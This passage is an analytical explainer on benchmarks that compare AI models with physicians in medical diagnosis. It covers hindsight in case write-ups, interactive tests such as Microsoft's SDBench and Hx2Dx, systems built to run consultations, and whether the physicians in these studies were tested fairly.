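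The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission. The paper describes the gap as widest at triage, which is true only against Physician 1. Against Physician 2, it was slightly wider after the emergency doctor's assessment, at about 20 points. Averaged over the two physicians, the lead was about the same at the first two stages and half as large at admission.

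The AI was ahead of both physicians at every stage, so its lead doesn't depend on tidy write-ups. The lead was smaller than on the Grey Matters cases, but those had a different scoring sheet, so it's unclear how much of the difference comes from the cases themselves.

But even an unedited chart is a clinician's summary. The triage record already contained a presumptive diagnosis. Later records added the emergency doctor's reasoning and, by admission, the admitting team's assessment and plan, which would normally name the suspected diagnosis. Part of the model's 81.6 per cent may come from following the judgement of clinicians who had examined the patient. The two internists could do the same, which may be one reason the gap narrowed.

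The sample was also small, at 76 patients. At triage the AI was right about 51 of them, Physician 1 about 42 and the other physician about 38. The AI's lead over Physician 1 was nine patients at triage and two at admission. The two graders gave the same score to only 54 per cent of the lists before they discussed their disagreements, which adds some noise. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield told the Science Media Centre that the paper doesn't analyse where the model fails. Its errors might be concentrated among elderly patients, people who don't speak English, or people with unusual symptoms, and an overall average would hide that.

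All of these cases came from one academic hospital. Aldo Faisal warned that good results in Boston reveal little about a 78-year-old with a head injury in a London emergency department. Random selection doesn't solve the case mix problem either, because Brodeur and colleagues drew only from patients admitted to general medicine or intensive care. That excluded surgical admissions and patients whom the emergency department treated and sent home. Rodman acknowledged in Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) that the AI would be unlikely to do as well with the records of someone who had spent a month in hospital.

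### Benchmarks built from real patients

Other researchers have since built much larger tests from hospital records. The chest-pain benchmark by Wu and colleagues, released in November 2026, uses records from the same Boston hospital and doesn't filter patients by diagnosis. The history in a discharge summary often gives away the diagnosis, because a doctor wrote it afterwards, so the researchers had an LLM rewrite each history as it would have read on arrival. They also raised the share of patients with time-critical conditions, such as a heart attack or a blood clot in the lung, from about one in six in the full collection to more than one in three among the 400 patients on whom they tested the models. This makes dangerous misses easier to count, but the average score no longer reflects the mix of patients who came to the hospital.

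The best of ten open-weight models was correct for only about half of these patients, far below the scores on vignettes, but the models had to order their own tests, and the researchers included none of the leading commercial systems. Four emergency physicians in Hangzhou did worse on the same set of patients. On the 307 cases that the researchers kept, the physicians averaged 2.70 on a five-point scale, against 3.41 for the best model, and missed 33.6 per cent of the time-critical conditions, against 24.8 per cent. The comparison is weak because the doctors read machine-translated cases from a foreign health system and each saw different patients. Still, it illustrates why a low AI score on real records is no evidence that AI's advantage over doctors is smaller there, unless somebody has tested doctors on the same records.

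That problem affects the benchmark that made headlines in September 2026. Yesil Science's *Medical AI fails at real-world clinical reasoning* (2026) reported that models scoring above 90 per cent on multiple-choice questions fell to barely 60 per cent on 1,245 real patient cases. The underlying paper, published in *npj Digital Medicine*, first appeared as a preprint, *The Illusion of Clinical Reasoning* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025). The preprint describes 1,245 questions, not patients. Chinese medical exams supplied 230 of the questions, and the rest concerned 203 real patients with bone, joint and sports injuries at eight hospitals.

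Scores fell more because the models had to read images than because the patients were real. GPT-4o answered 95 per cent of the exam questions about written clinical notes correctly. When models had to diagnose patients from X-rays and other scans, also by multiple choice, the leading ones scored between 20 and 40 per cent, and guessing would have scored 20. When models had to write their own diagnosis or treatment plan, none that looked at the images itself reached 60 per cent. But when Wang and colleagues gave text-only models the radiologists' reports instead of the images, the best of them, MedGPT, reached 83.3 per cent on diagnosis. This is good evidence that the models of 2024 and 2025 were poor at reading scans, and that a test whose text already includes the radiologist's findings hides this weakness. We can learn little from it about the gap between AI and clinicians, because no clinicians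 took the test and the models, which included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are several generations old.

The 203 patients also differed from those seen in a typical week, because the researchers excluded anyone without the necessary scans and anyone whose record already stated a diagnosis. They describe the remaining cases as "textbook-like", with signs and symptoms that fit together, and say this may have made the models look better than they would on messier cases.

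Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports a similar drop on BRIDGE, a benchmark of clinical text from Mass General Brigham. Top models can score about 92 on medical exams, but the best result on BRIDGE was 44.8 per cent. BRIDGE tests how well a model understands health records and consultations, a different task from answering exam questions, and neither figure comes with a doctor's score for comparison.

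Researchers can also choose real cases that make the AI look bad. *ClinEdge* (2026) collects 32 real patient cases, mostly with X-rays, and presents them as edge cases on which frontier models fail. Several of its multiple-choice questions use the models' own wrong answers as the false options. The collection is useful for finding weaknesses, but it is biased as an estimate of how often an AI would be wrong in a clinic, in the opposite direction from the NEJM case records.

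### Common complaints

The AI's lead on routine patients mattered most in the invented clinic, but few studies have measured it. The *Science* study's five probability questions covered primary care topics and bear on the worry that LLMs overrate rare diseases. According to Li, the paper's supplementary data show that every group, human and AI, overestimated the likelihood of uncommon conditions. The model's estimates were much better than the clinicians' on one question, about the likelihood of heart disease after a test result. So overestimating rare conditions doesn't necessarily make the AI less accurate than doctors, if they overestimate them too.

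*Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison, using 150 invented primary-care patients written up in Polish. An AI product called Doctorina and eight physicians (five specialists and three in training) held simulated consultations with these patients. Doctorina's first diagnosis was correct for 82 per cent of the patients, compared with 57 per cent for the physicians. Four general-purpose models scored between 66.7 and 78.7 per cent, so AI's lead didn't depend on one product.

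The researchers also graded the cases by complexity:

| Complexity | Cases | Doctorina | Physicians | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (simplest) | 97 | 83.5% | 63.9% | 19.6 |
| Level 2 | 38 | 78.9% | 47.4% | 31.5 |
| Level 3 | 15 | 80.0% | 36.7% | 43.3 |

The AI did about equally well at every level, while the physicians' score fell by almost half. This is what we would expect if hard cases exaggerate the gap, but only 15 cases were at the top level, so the differences between levels could be chance. In a clinic with 90 per cent of patients at level 1, 8 per cent at level 2 and 2 per cent at level 3, the AI's lead would be about 21 points, compared with 25 on the test. On these figures, adjusting for case mix removes only a few points of the lead, whereas in the invented clinic it removed nearly all of it.

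There are reasons to discount the 21 points. The company behind Doctorina ran the study, and eight physicians are a small group to represent primary care. The patients were also synthetic, and each had an assigned diagnosis for the AI and the physicians to find. The study therefore can't show what the AI would do with people whose symptoms are never explained, like those who left the Boston hospital with a diagnosis of "chest pain".

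## Whether the AI has to gather the information itself

One patient in Microsoft's benchmark was in hospital for alcohol withdrawal and became intoxicated from drinking hand sanitiser. The case would be easy if a vignette mentioned the hand sanitiser, but in the version that Nori and colleagues used, the test-taker had to think of asking about it. OpenAI's o3 model, working alone, did not ask. It fixed on a toxic reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and an EEG, and gave the wrong diagnosis after spending $3,431. When the same model ran inside Microsoft's MAI-DxO system, it asked about hand sanitiser before ordering any tests. The simulated patient admitted drinking it, and a targeted test confirmed it, for a total cost of $795.

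A vignette doesn't test information gathering, because its writer has already chosen the questions, examined the patient, ordered the tests and decided when to stop. Most studies that add these steps back did not test doctors, so they can measure how far the AI's score falls but not how much its lead over doctors shrinks.

### Microsoft's Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark

Nori and colleagues built SDBench from 304 consecutive NEJM cases published between 2017 and 2025. They kept the 56 newest cases hidden from the development team until the design of MAI-DxO was final. Every case follows the same procedure:

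1. The test-taker, human or AI, reads a summary of two or three sentences. One of them describes a 52-year-old man in Argentina with fever and failing lungs, cloudy patches on his scans and a high red-cell count.
2. The test-taker can then ask about the history or examination, order tests, or commit to a diagnosis. Orders have to be specific, so "blood work" isn't enough.
3. The gatekeeper, OpenAI's o4-mini model, reads each request and looks up the answer in the full case file, which includes the diagnosis. Its instructions are to refuse vague requests, interpret nothing and give no hints.
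4. If the original doctors never ran the requested test, the gatekeeper invents a result that fits the rest of the case and doesn't mention that it is invented. In early trials it had replied "Not Available", which told the test-taker that the idea was off the track.
5. Once the test-taker commits, a judge model (o3) compares the answer with the published diagnosis and scores it from 1 to 5. A score of 4 or more counts as correct, because treatment would be largely the same.
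6. Another program adds up the cost, at $300 for each visit plus the price of every test on a large American health system's price list.

Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper model's replies, flagged eight as possible problems and decided that none had given away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses and disagreed with the judge model on five. In four of those, they thought its grade was too strict.

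MAI-DxO is a set of instructions that makes one LLM play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, another picks tests that would separate them, and a third argues against the favourite. The fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the last checks the panel's work for consistency. The preprint gives these results for all 304 cases:

| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
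|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget limit | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

MAI-DxO improved o3's accuracy only slightly, and the gain was not statistically significant without the combined panels. Weaker models gained more, and the average gain across models from several companies was 11 points. An AI's score on an interactive test therefore depends partly on how its developers prompt it to ask questions, and a test that gives models only a bare instruction may underestimate them.

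The version in *Science* added 325 records of emergency department admissions. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO correctly diagnosed 83.2 per cent of the NEJM cases and 80.3 per cent of the emergency cases, while generalist physicians averaged 36.1 and 46.8 per cent. The AI therefore led by 47 and 33.5 points. When McDuff and colleagues gave everyone the whole write-up, the AI's lead over doctors with search was 14.7 points. The comparison is rough because the AI systems, the doctors and the marking all differed between the two studies, but the AI still led when it had to ask for information. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that Microsoft plans a hospital study and that the simulation did not establish what would happen to patients.

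### What the gatekeeper makes easier

With the gatekeeper, the AI has to choose which questions to ask and which tests to order, and decide when to stop, as a clinician does in practice. It still doesn't examine the patient. It now has to ask for the physical examination findings, but they are still findings that a doctor recorded.

The gatekeeper is also an unusually good source of information. Nori and colleagues designed it to answer questions about the history in clinical language, and they compare the task to reading a medical record. Real patients forget when the pain started, leave out the drug they are embarrassed about, or use "dizzy" for three different things. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (2026) reports that clinical language models lose accuracy when patients describe their illness in their own words. The study also had a model tidy patients' own accounts into standard vignettes,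 with instructions to keep every symptom, date and number and drop money worries, family pressures and emotions.

The AI's accuracy also depends on the patient. *MedRoundsQA* (2026), a test of consultations over several turns, kept the medical facts of each case fixed and changed how the patient talked. Accuracy fell substantially when the patient spoke in broken language and also fell when the patient had a blue-collar job, but the patient's emotional state made little difference. Simulated patients can be made difficult, as in *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026), which started from real GP consultations and made some patients vague or disoriented. Two senior physicians audited 32 of the conversations and found the patients' replies largely plausible.

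A patient who volunteers relevant details can hide a model's failure to ask for them. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) tests chat assistants by having simulated users with different personalities ask the same health question. In one pair of conversations, a caregiver wanted a treatment plan confirmed for a child. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra answered the question and advised contacting the paediatrician or pharmacist that day, but several details of the child's history never came up. A more forthcoming caregiver mentioned an earlier parasitic infection, an allergy and possible sources of exposure, and the model made good use of all this information, which it hadn't asked for.

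The gatekeeper might also help the AI because it knows the answer. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tested this on 27,489 emergency admissions from MIMIC, a collection of Boston hospital records. Telling the simulator the diagnosis made its invented laboratory results at most 1.4 points more revealing, according to statistical models trained on real results. The gatekeeper-style simulators lost much of the diagnostic information that real results carry.

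An exploratory part of the same audit is less reassuring. Real patients sometimes have a normal result where a textbook would predict an abnormal one. A gatekeeper given the full file replaced such results with the textbook value 61 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for one given only the patient's main complaint. On 175 cases in which blood and urine tests usually settle the diagnosis, an AI agent had the right answer in its top five 9 percentage points more often when its results came from the gatekeeper with the full file. The sample is small, and the gatekeepers were open models weaker than the leading ones. They also generated every laboratory result, whereas SDBench's gatekeeper generates only the missing ones.

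Zhu and colleagues found a much larger effect from the text that describes the patient at the start. Most benchmarks built from hospital records take this text from the discharge summary, whose author knew how the case ended. Four LLMs had to choose among fifty categories of disease. They were right 25.4 per cent of the time when they read only the triage record and the patient's earlier medical history, 39.7 per cent with a benchmark-style summary, and 45.3 per cent with the history from the discharge summary. Deleting disease names didn't narrow the difference, because other words still pointed to the diagnosis. For example, "melena", the term for black stools, suggests bleeding in the gut.

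Agents that could order real test results still scored 7 to 12 points higher when given the hindsight text. These figures are upper limits on the effect of hindsight, because the records contain no history written at the bedside on arrival, and a doctor asking good questions would have obtained some of the extra detail.

### How much accuracy an interview costs

Well before SDBench, researchers had found that LLMs were less accurate when they had to interview the patient. Johri and colleagues' CRAFT-MD, published in *Nature Medicine* in January 2025, tested LLMs on the same cases as vignettes and as interviews with a simulated patient. GPT-4 was right in 82 per cent of cases when it read the vignette and chose from a list of answers, 49 per cent when it read the vignette without a list, and 26 per cent when it interviewed the patient without a list. Removing the list lowered accuracy more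 than adding the interview did, so comparing a multiple-choice vignette score with an open-ended interview score would wrongly attribute both drops to the interview.

*A Multi-AI Agent Framework for Interactive Neurosurgical Education and Evaluation* repeated the exercise with neurosurgical board questions and some patients with impaired consciousness. Accuracy fell again, but improved when the system gave the model structured access to objective findings.

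Hager and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test on the hospital records of 2,400 MIMIC patients who had one of four common abdominal conditions, such as appendicitis. According to *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), the models had to request the physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging before they gave a diagnosis and treatment plan. They did worse than doctors, but they were open models of the Llama 2 generation, which hospitals would not choose today.

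*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026), the largest recent test, turned 1,000 NEJM cases into simulated consultations for current models. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming, and has fifty turns. A simulated patient answers only what the model asks, briefly and in everyday language. A separate program returns examination findings and test results from the published case, or reports that a test is unavailable if the original doctors never did it. Each model also received the same cases with the patient's script and every result in a single prompt.

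Every model scored 25 to 36 points lower in the interview. The researchers then took the consultations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, removed the diagnosis from each, and asked each of the other models to finish them.

| Model | Whole case at once | Own interview | Loss | GLM's interview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 36.5 | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | 25.3 | 54.4% |
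| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 24.8 | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 36.2 | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 34.3 | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 34.2 | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 29.4 | 44.9% |

Ravenda and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from poor questioning and little from poor reasoning. The experiment supports this for the three weakest models, where better questions recovered about two-thirds of the loss. But better questions recovered only a quarter of the loss for GPT-6 Luna and less than a sixth for DeepSeek.

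The researchers attribute the rest to evidence that even GLM never asked for. That is probably part of it, but the model also has to work from a long conversation in lay language instead of an organised record, and the conversation may be harder to use even when it contains the same facts.

The complete-case scores are also higher than an ordinary vignette would produce, because the prompt included every documented investigation, which in some cases meant the biopsy or culture that settled the diagnosis. Researchers who turn NEJM case records into vignettes, as McDuff and colleagues did, remove such results. The gap in scores between an ordinary vignette and an interview is therefore probably smaller than 25 to 36 points.

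AI did much worse here than on SDBench, although both draw on NEJM cases and Ravenda and colleagues mark more generously, counting an answer that names only the right kind of disease as a success. One likely reason is the choice of models. The researchers say that larger reasoning models and specialised medical models still need testing, and these seven didn't get the kind of structured prompting that MAI-DxO provides. Another likely reason is that the patient answers like a person with little to say, while SDBench's gatekeeper answers like a medical record. *Hx2Dx* also didn't test doctors, so the 25 to 36 points can't be converted into a change in the AI's lead.

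Asking more questions is not enough by itself. For most models in the Hx2Dx consultations, those that ended in a wrong diagnosis were slightly longer than those that ended in a right one. In *MedRoundsQA*, accuracy barely improved beyond a short interview, even though the models' questions became more relevant. In *Japanese Stroke LLM Evaluation* (2026), which tested history-taking for stroke, Gemini 3.1 Pro asked few questions and seemed to move to a diagnosis or plan too early, while Qwen3-Max asked 20 questions on average and still earned only 61 per cent of the marks for its history.

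### Systems built to run the whole consultation

The general-purpose models in those tests were not designed to see patients. Two systems that were appeared together in *Nature* in June 2026.

Jakob Kather's team at TU Dresden tested MIRA, an AI that works inside a simulated electronic health record, on 574 real emergency cases. MIRA interviews the patient by chat. A second AI plays the patient and gives answers that match the history in the clinical notes, according to Nature Asia. MIRA then orders tests, interprets the results and prepares treatment decisions, choosing from more than 85,000 possible actions. With so many options, it can't find the right test by elimination, as it might on a multiple-choice exam.

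TU Dresden (2026) says that MIRA performed at the level of physicians and in some areas diagnosed more accurately than the physicians it was compared with. The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies* gives pancreatic cancer and pneumonia as examples. It adds that the base models behind both *Nature* systems were already out of date. Newer ones would probably score higher.

The audit by Zhu and colleagues, by contrast, suggests that MIRA's score may be too high. MIRA's cases derive from MIMIC, which holds no history written when the patient arrived, so the notes behind its simulated patient were probably written by someone who knew the diagnosis. If the physicians worked from the same histories, they had the same help, and MIRA's lead could hold even if both scores are too high. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona National Supercomputing Centre, in Science Media Centre Spain's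 *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026), describes both systems as research developments that no hospital has yet deployed.

Google's AMIE has been tested with the most realistic simulated patients, because trained actors played them. In a 2025 study by Tu and colleagues, the actors worked through 159 scripted cases in typed consultations with either AMIE or one of 20 primary care doctors, without knowing which. Specialists who read the results judged AMIE's lists of diagnoses more accurate than the doctors'.

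The researchers also ran a version of the transcript swap, asking AMIE for a diagnosis based on the doctors' conversations. It did about as well with these as with its own. So in these consultations, AMIE was roughly as good as the doctors at getting information from patients and better at interpreting it. *Hx2Dx* lacks this comparison, which favours the view that AI keeps its lead when it takes the history itself. The evidence is limited because the actors knew their scripts and the doctors were typing to patients they would normally see and examine.

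The 2026 *Nature* paper extended AMIE from one consultation to three outpatient visits by the same simulated patient. The Decoder reports that AMIE's treatment and testing plans were more accurate than the doctors'. Topol, in *Agentic AI Comes to Medicine*, describes a separate set of 600 questions about medicines, where AMIE scored 58 per cent on the harder questions and the doctors scored 48 per cent, even though the doctors could look things up. Google has since tried AMIE with real patients.

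None of these tests includes time pressure, because the simulated patient waits as long as the AI needs. Meincke, Terwiesch and Huchzermeier (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs for Dynamic, Multimodal Clinical Decision-Making*, put an AI agent into a medical training simulator where the patient's condition changes while the player decides. In four scenarios, the agent had to interpret text, sound and images in real time, and it stabilised the patients and solved complex cases. The researchers compared its performance with more than 14,000 runs by medical students and with one expert emergency physician. Four scenarios are too few to establish a success rate, and students are a weak comparison group, but the result is some evidence that LLMs can handle a case that is still changing.

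### Early lists and final diagnoses

At the start of a consultation, a doctor needs a list of possible diagnoses, called a differential diagnosis, to decide what to ask next. Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, tested 21 models, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on this stage and four others. They used 29 teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. The models received each case in stages and answered questions with several correct options. They often failed more than 80 per cent of the questions on the differential diagnosis, and failed least often on the final diagnosis.

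The researchers interpret this as a flaw in how LLMs reason. They think that doctors keep several possibilities open, while models settle on one answer too soon. Some of the failure rate, however, comes from the marking. A model passed a question only if it included every correct option and no incorrect one. Suppose that a question offers eight possible diagnoses and that a model judges each of them correctly 82 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Its chance of getting all eight right is

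0.82⁸ ≈ 0.20

so it fails the question 80 per cent of the time. A model with exactly the same skill would fail only 18 per cent of questions that had a single thing to get right, as a final diagnosis usually does. The figures in this example are invented, but the study's own data point the same way. Overall accuracy was between 81 and 90 per cent for all 21 models. In the researchers' regression, which used accuracy and not complete success, final-diagnosis questions came out about 21 points ahead of differential questions. That is a real difference, and a much smaller one than the failure rates suggest. The marking also can't distinguish a model that named too few diseases from one that named too many, so it is weak evidence that models settle too early.

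Rao and colleagues switched off the models' optional reasoning settings and web search, and they describe the scores as a baseline, not the best the models could do. They tested no clinicians and say the study was not designed to compare models with people. Doctors marked by the same all-or-nothing rule might also fail most of the differential questions.

The study tests information gathering only in part, though some people have also taken it as evidence on this. The models didn't have to ask for anything, because they received the next part of each case whatever they had answered. A poor list lost the model a mark, but in a consultation it could have led to the wrong questions and made every later step harder.

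### When the format hides what the AI would do

A written case can also make an AI look worse than it is. Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT Health, OpenAI's health service for the public, on triage, which means deciding how urgently somebody needs care. It underestimated the urgency of 52 per cent of the cases that the reference standard classed as emergencies. It directed patients with diabetic ketoacidosis or impending respiratory failure to get assessed within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

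Critics of the study objected that the model had to pick one level of urgency from a fixed list, while people who use the service write in their own words and get an explanation back. A reply might advise an appointment tomorrow but tell the patient to go to hospital at once if breathing becomes harder. A patient already struggling to breathe would know to go, but a grader who saw only the chosen level would record a missed emergency.

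The vignette format also prevents the AI from asking questions. A nurse on a telephone helpline who wasn't sure about a patient's breathing would ask whether the patient could finish a sentence, and an AI in a live chat could do the same. When a vignette has a fixed list of answers, the AI has to guess, so a model that would have asked scores lower than it would in a conversation.

That only helps if the model asks questions. GPT-6 Astra was free to question the caregiver in *PersonaChatBench* but left much of the child's history unexplored. Removing the fixed list would therefore correct for the answers the model had to fit into it, but not necessarily for the questions it didn't ask.

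## Whether the clinicians were tested fairly

Doctors score lower, and an AI's lead over them widens, when researchers recruit them from the wrong specialty, take away their reference books or make them work alone in an unfamiliar format. In Microsoft's tests of MAI-DxO, for example, doctors worked under more than one set of rules. They averaged about 20 per cent in the 2025 preprint. In the version that *Science* published in October 2026, they averaged between 22 and 47 per cent, depending on what they had to diagnose and what they could look up.

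### The doctors in Microsoft's preprint

Nori and colleagues recruited 21 doctors practising in the United States or the United Kingdom. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists, and the group's median experience was 12 years. When King and Nori announced the results, they called these doctors "experts". The doctors may well have been experts in general practice, but the test consisted of difficult hospital cases.

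The doctors questioned the same gatekeeper program as the AI did, through a text chat window, and had to give one final diagnosis. They worked only on the 56 newest of the 304 cases. Each doctor finished 36 cases on average, for a total of 764 diagnoses, or almost 14 per case. Their average accuracy was 19.9 per cent, and the best doctor reached 41 per cent.

| Condition | Doctors in the preprint | Doctors treating such a patient |
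|---|---|---|
| Specialty | Primary care or general hospital medicine | Usually specialists, after a referral |
| References | No search engines, LLMs or other online sources | Textbooks, guidelines and search |
| Colleagues | None | Consultations and case conferences |
| Time | No limit, but 11.8 minutes per case on average | Often days |
| Contact with the patient | Typed questions to a program | Conversation and physical examination |

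The doctors had no time limit, but the researchers asked them to complete as many cases as possible during the study, which encourages haste. At 11.8 minutes a case, each doctor spent about seven hours on the whole task. A fee per case could also encourage doctors to guess and move on, while a bonus for each correct diagnosis would encourage them to think longer. The preprint's description of the doctors' task mentions neither form of payment.

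Doctors in less of a hurry might have ordered more tests, but this can't explain much of the AI's lead. The doctors in the study requested 7.2 tests per case on average, at a total cost of $2,963, and those who spent more tended to be right more often. But the version of MAI-DxO with a limited budget spent less per case than the doctors and was right about four times as often.

The chat format probably also lowered the doctors' scores somewhat. They are used to seeing the patient, whereas an LLM does all its work in text. The gatekeeper also refused vague requests that a colleague on a ward would have understood. The doctors had 36 cases to get used to the interface, but nobody told them along the way whether their diagnoses were right.

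One mismatch favoured the doctors. The AI systems' headline scores cover all 304 cases, but the systems tended to do better on the 56 that the doctors saw, so the AI's lead would have been slightly larger on identical cases.

Physicians were barred from using references because a doctor with a search engine might have found the published diagnoses of the NEJM cases, which are online, and because some search engines now answer with AI-written summaries. Nori and colleagues still describe their physician scores as only "a first-order approximation".

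### What changed in the 2026 paper

The Korean news article *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026) reports that the doctors who worked on the NEJM cases in the *Science* paper were right 22 per cent of the time without references and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet search. ICT&health reported the second figure as 36.1 per cent, alongside 46.8 per cent for emergency admissions.

| Test | MAI-DxO | Doctors | AI's lead |
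|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 preprint, NEJM cases, no references | 85.5% | 19.9% | 65.6 |
| 2026 paper, NEJM cases, no references | 83.2% | 22% | 61 |
| 2026 paper, NEJM cases, textbooks and internet | 83.2% | 36.1% | 47.1 |
| 2026 paper, emergency admissions | 80.3% | 46.8% | 33.5 |

The doctors scored 20 per cent in the preprint and 36 per cent with references in the 2026 paper. References can account for at most 14 of those 16 points, because the doctors in the 2026 paper scored 22 per cent without them. They account for all 14 only if the doctors and cases were alike with and without references, and 박 doesn't report how many doctors worked under each condition or how Microsoft assigned them. The size of the benchmark doesn't show how many cases they saw, since the preprint's benchmark also had 304 NEJM cases and its doctors worked on only 56 of them.

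An older study by McDuff and colleagues found a similar effect, with internists gaining about 11 points from search, also on NEJM case records. Search therefore seems to be worth 11 to 14 points on cases like these. The true value could be lower if any of Microsoft's doctors found the published case online, which is the reason the company banned searching.

The doctors' score of 46.8 per cent reflects the different cases as well as the rules on using references. If the doctors could use references for the emergency cases too, the change of cases alone raised their score by 10.7 points. If they couldn't, the right comparison is with the 22 per cent, and the change of cases raised their score by about 25 points. MAI-DxO scored 2.9 points lower on the emergency cases than on the NEJM ones. We would expect this pattern if rare diseases are harder for doctors than for an LLM.

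The 33.5-point lead is therefore the most relevant of the four to ordinary hospital work. It is about half the size of the preprint's, but still large. These doctors were also generalists, so Panthagani's complaint about the April 2026 *Science* paper, which included internists but no emergency physicians, also applies here.

### Specialists and teams

Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors in Microsoft's study weren't specialists working together on difficult cases. 박 cites the same objection from the technology site TechCrunch, which noted that specialists or teams from several departments would handle such difficult diagnoses in a real hospital.

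Nori and colleagues themselves ask whether researchers should compare AI with individual physicians or with whole hospital teams, and they leave the question open. Medicine divides its work between generalists and specialists because nobody can master all of it, but they argue that an LLM has a generalist's range and a specialist's depth. They give the example of a patient with an undiagnosed cancer. A primary care physician forms some early ideas and refers the patient to an oncologist, who orders the advanced tests and makes the diagnosis. In their test, the primary care physician had to do the oncologist's part too.

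MAI-DxO simulates a team, while each clinician worked alone. This difference doesn't explain most of MAI-DxO's lead, because the simulated panel added at most 7 points to o3's score on its own.

Doctors can be much less accurate alone than when their answers are combined. In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians vs Individual Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) took 1,572 cases that members of an online platform, the Human Diagnosis Project, had solved independently, and combined the members' lists of diagnoses by formula. Individuals were right 62.5 per cent of the time and groups of nine 85.6 per cent. Specialists working alone on cases in their own field were right 66.3 per cent of the time, less often than pairs of doctors. The doctors never spoke to each other, so the gain came only from pooling their answers.

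We can't simply add that gain to the doctors' score on Microsoft's cases, which were much harder. But a rough calculation gives an upper limit. Suppose that nine doctors each have a 22 per cent chance of getting a case right, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them has the answer is

1 − 0.78⁹ ≈ 0.89

which is higher than MAI-DxO's 83.2 per cent. A real group would do worse than this, probably much worse, because the same cases defeat most doctors and because the group would have to recognise which of its members was right. Microsoft's own data would allow a better estimate, since the preprint's doctors produced almost 14 answers for every case.

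Across whole groups of studies, the result has depended on whether the AI was compared with specialists or generalists. In the meta-analysis of 83 studies that Takahashi and colleagues summarise, expert physicians did 15.8 points better than the AI, while non-experts (mainly doctors in training) did 0.6 points better, which is practically a tie.

The meta-analysis covers models of GPT-4's generation, so its AI scores are out of date. The 15-point difference between the two kinds of doctor is less likely to be, because it doesn't depend on the model. But it is an average over studies that used different cases, and the experts may have had harder or easier ones.

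*Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning* (Guo, Du and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with a test that gave doctors and LLMs identical questions. It used 125 questions from the exam Chinese doctors must pass before performing prenatal ultrasound screening. Two prenatal ultrasound doctors, a chief physician with more than 15 years in the subspecialty and an attending physician with five to eight years' experience, answered them without references. Three LLMs had one attempt at each question, with no special prompting.

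| Questions | Chief physician | Attending physician | Grok-4 | ChatGPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 125 | 89.6% | 80.0% | 84.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% |
| 20 clinical vignettes | 95.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
| 47 linked questions on developing cases | 93.6% | 76.6% | 95.7% | 89.4% | 91.5% |

Across all 125 questions, the differences between the five test-takers were not statistically significant. On the vignettes, the best LLM scored 25 points below the chief physician and 5 points above the attending physician. If the study had included only one of these doctors, its headline could have been that the LLM did better or worse than clinicians, depending on the doctor.

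Guo and colleagues conclude that LLMs are good at recalling knowledge but not yet ready to reason independently in this field. The evidence for that is thin. They describe the chief physician's lead on the vignettes as significant, with P = 0.016, but this is the result for all five test-takers together. The lead over Grok-4 was five questions out of twenty. Even if the chief physician was right on every question where the two of them differed, an exact test gives

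2 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.06

which just misses the usual threshold of 0.05. The LLMs also did very well on the linked questions, which required reasoning about a case as it developed. And one chief physician can't stand for all chief physicians. Takahashi and colleagues make a similar objection to a group of six studies in which LLMs outscored doctors, arguing that they had too few valid data points to show that the doctors were worse.

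A sensible rule is to compare the AI with whoever would otherwise treat the patient. For a patient with a hard-to-diagnose illness in a Boston teaching hospital, that is a team of specialists who can consult the medical literature. In a remote clinic, it may be one unaided generalist, as in the preprint. The same benchmark gap can therefore be about right for the clinic but much too large for the hospital.

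### What doctors know and what they do

The test conditions discussed so far make doctors look worse than they are. Vignettes can also make doctors look better than they are, because doctors do not always do with patients what they say they would do on paper. Researchers have measured this "know-do gap" by testing the same clinicians on vignettes and on standardised patients who arrive unannounced.

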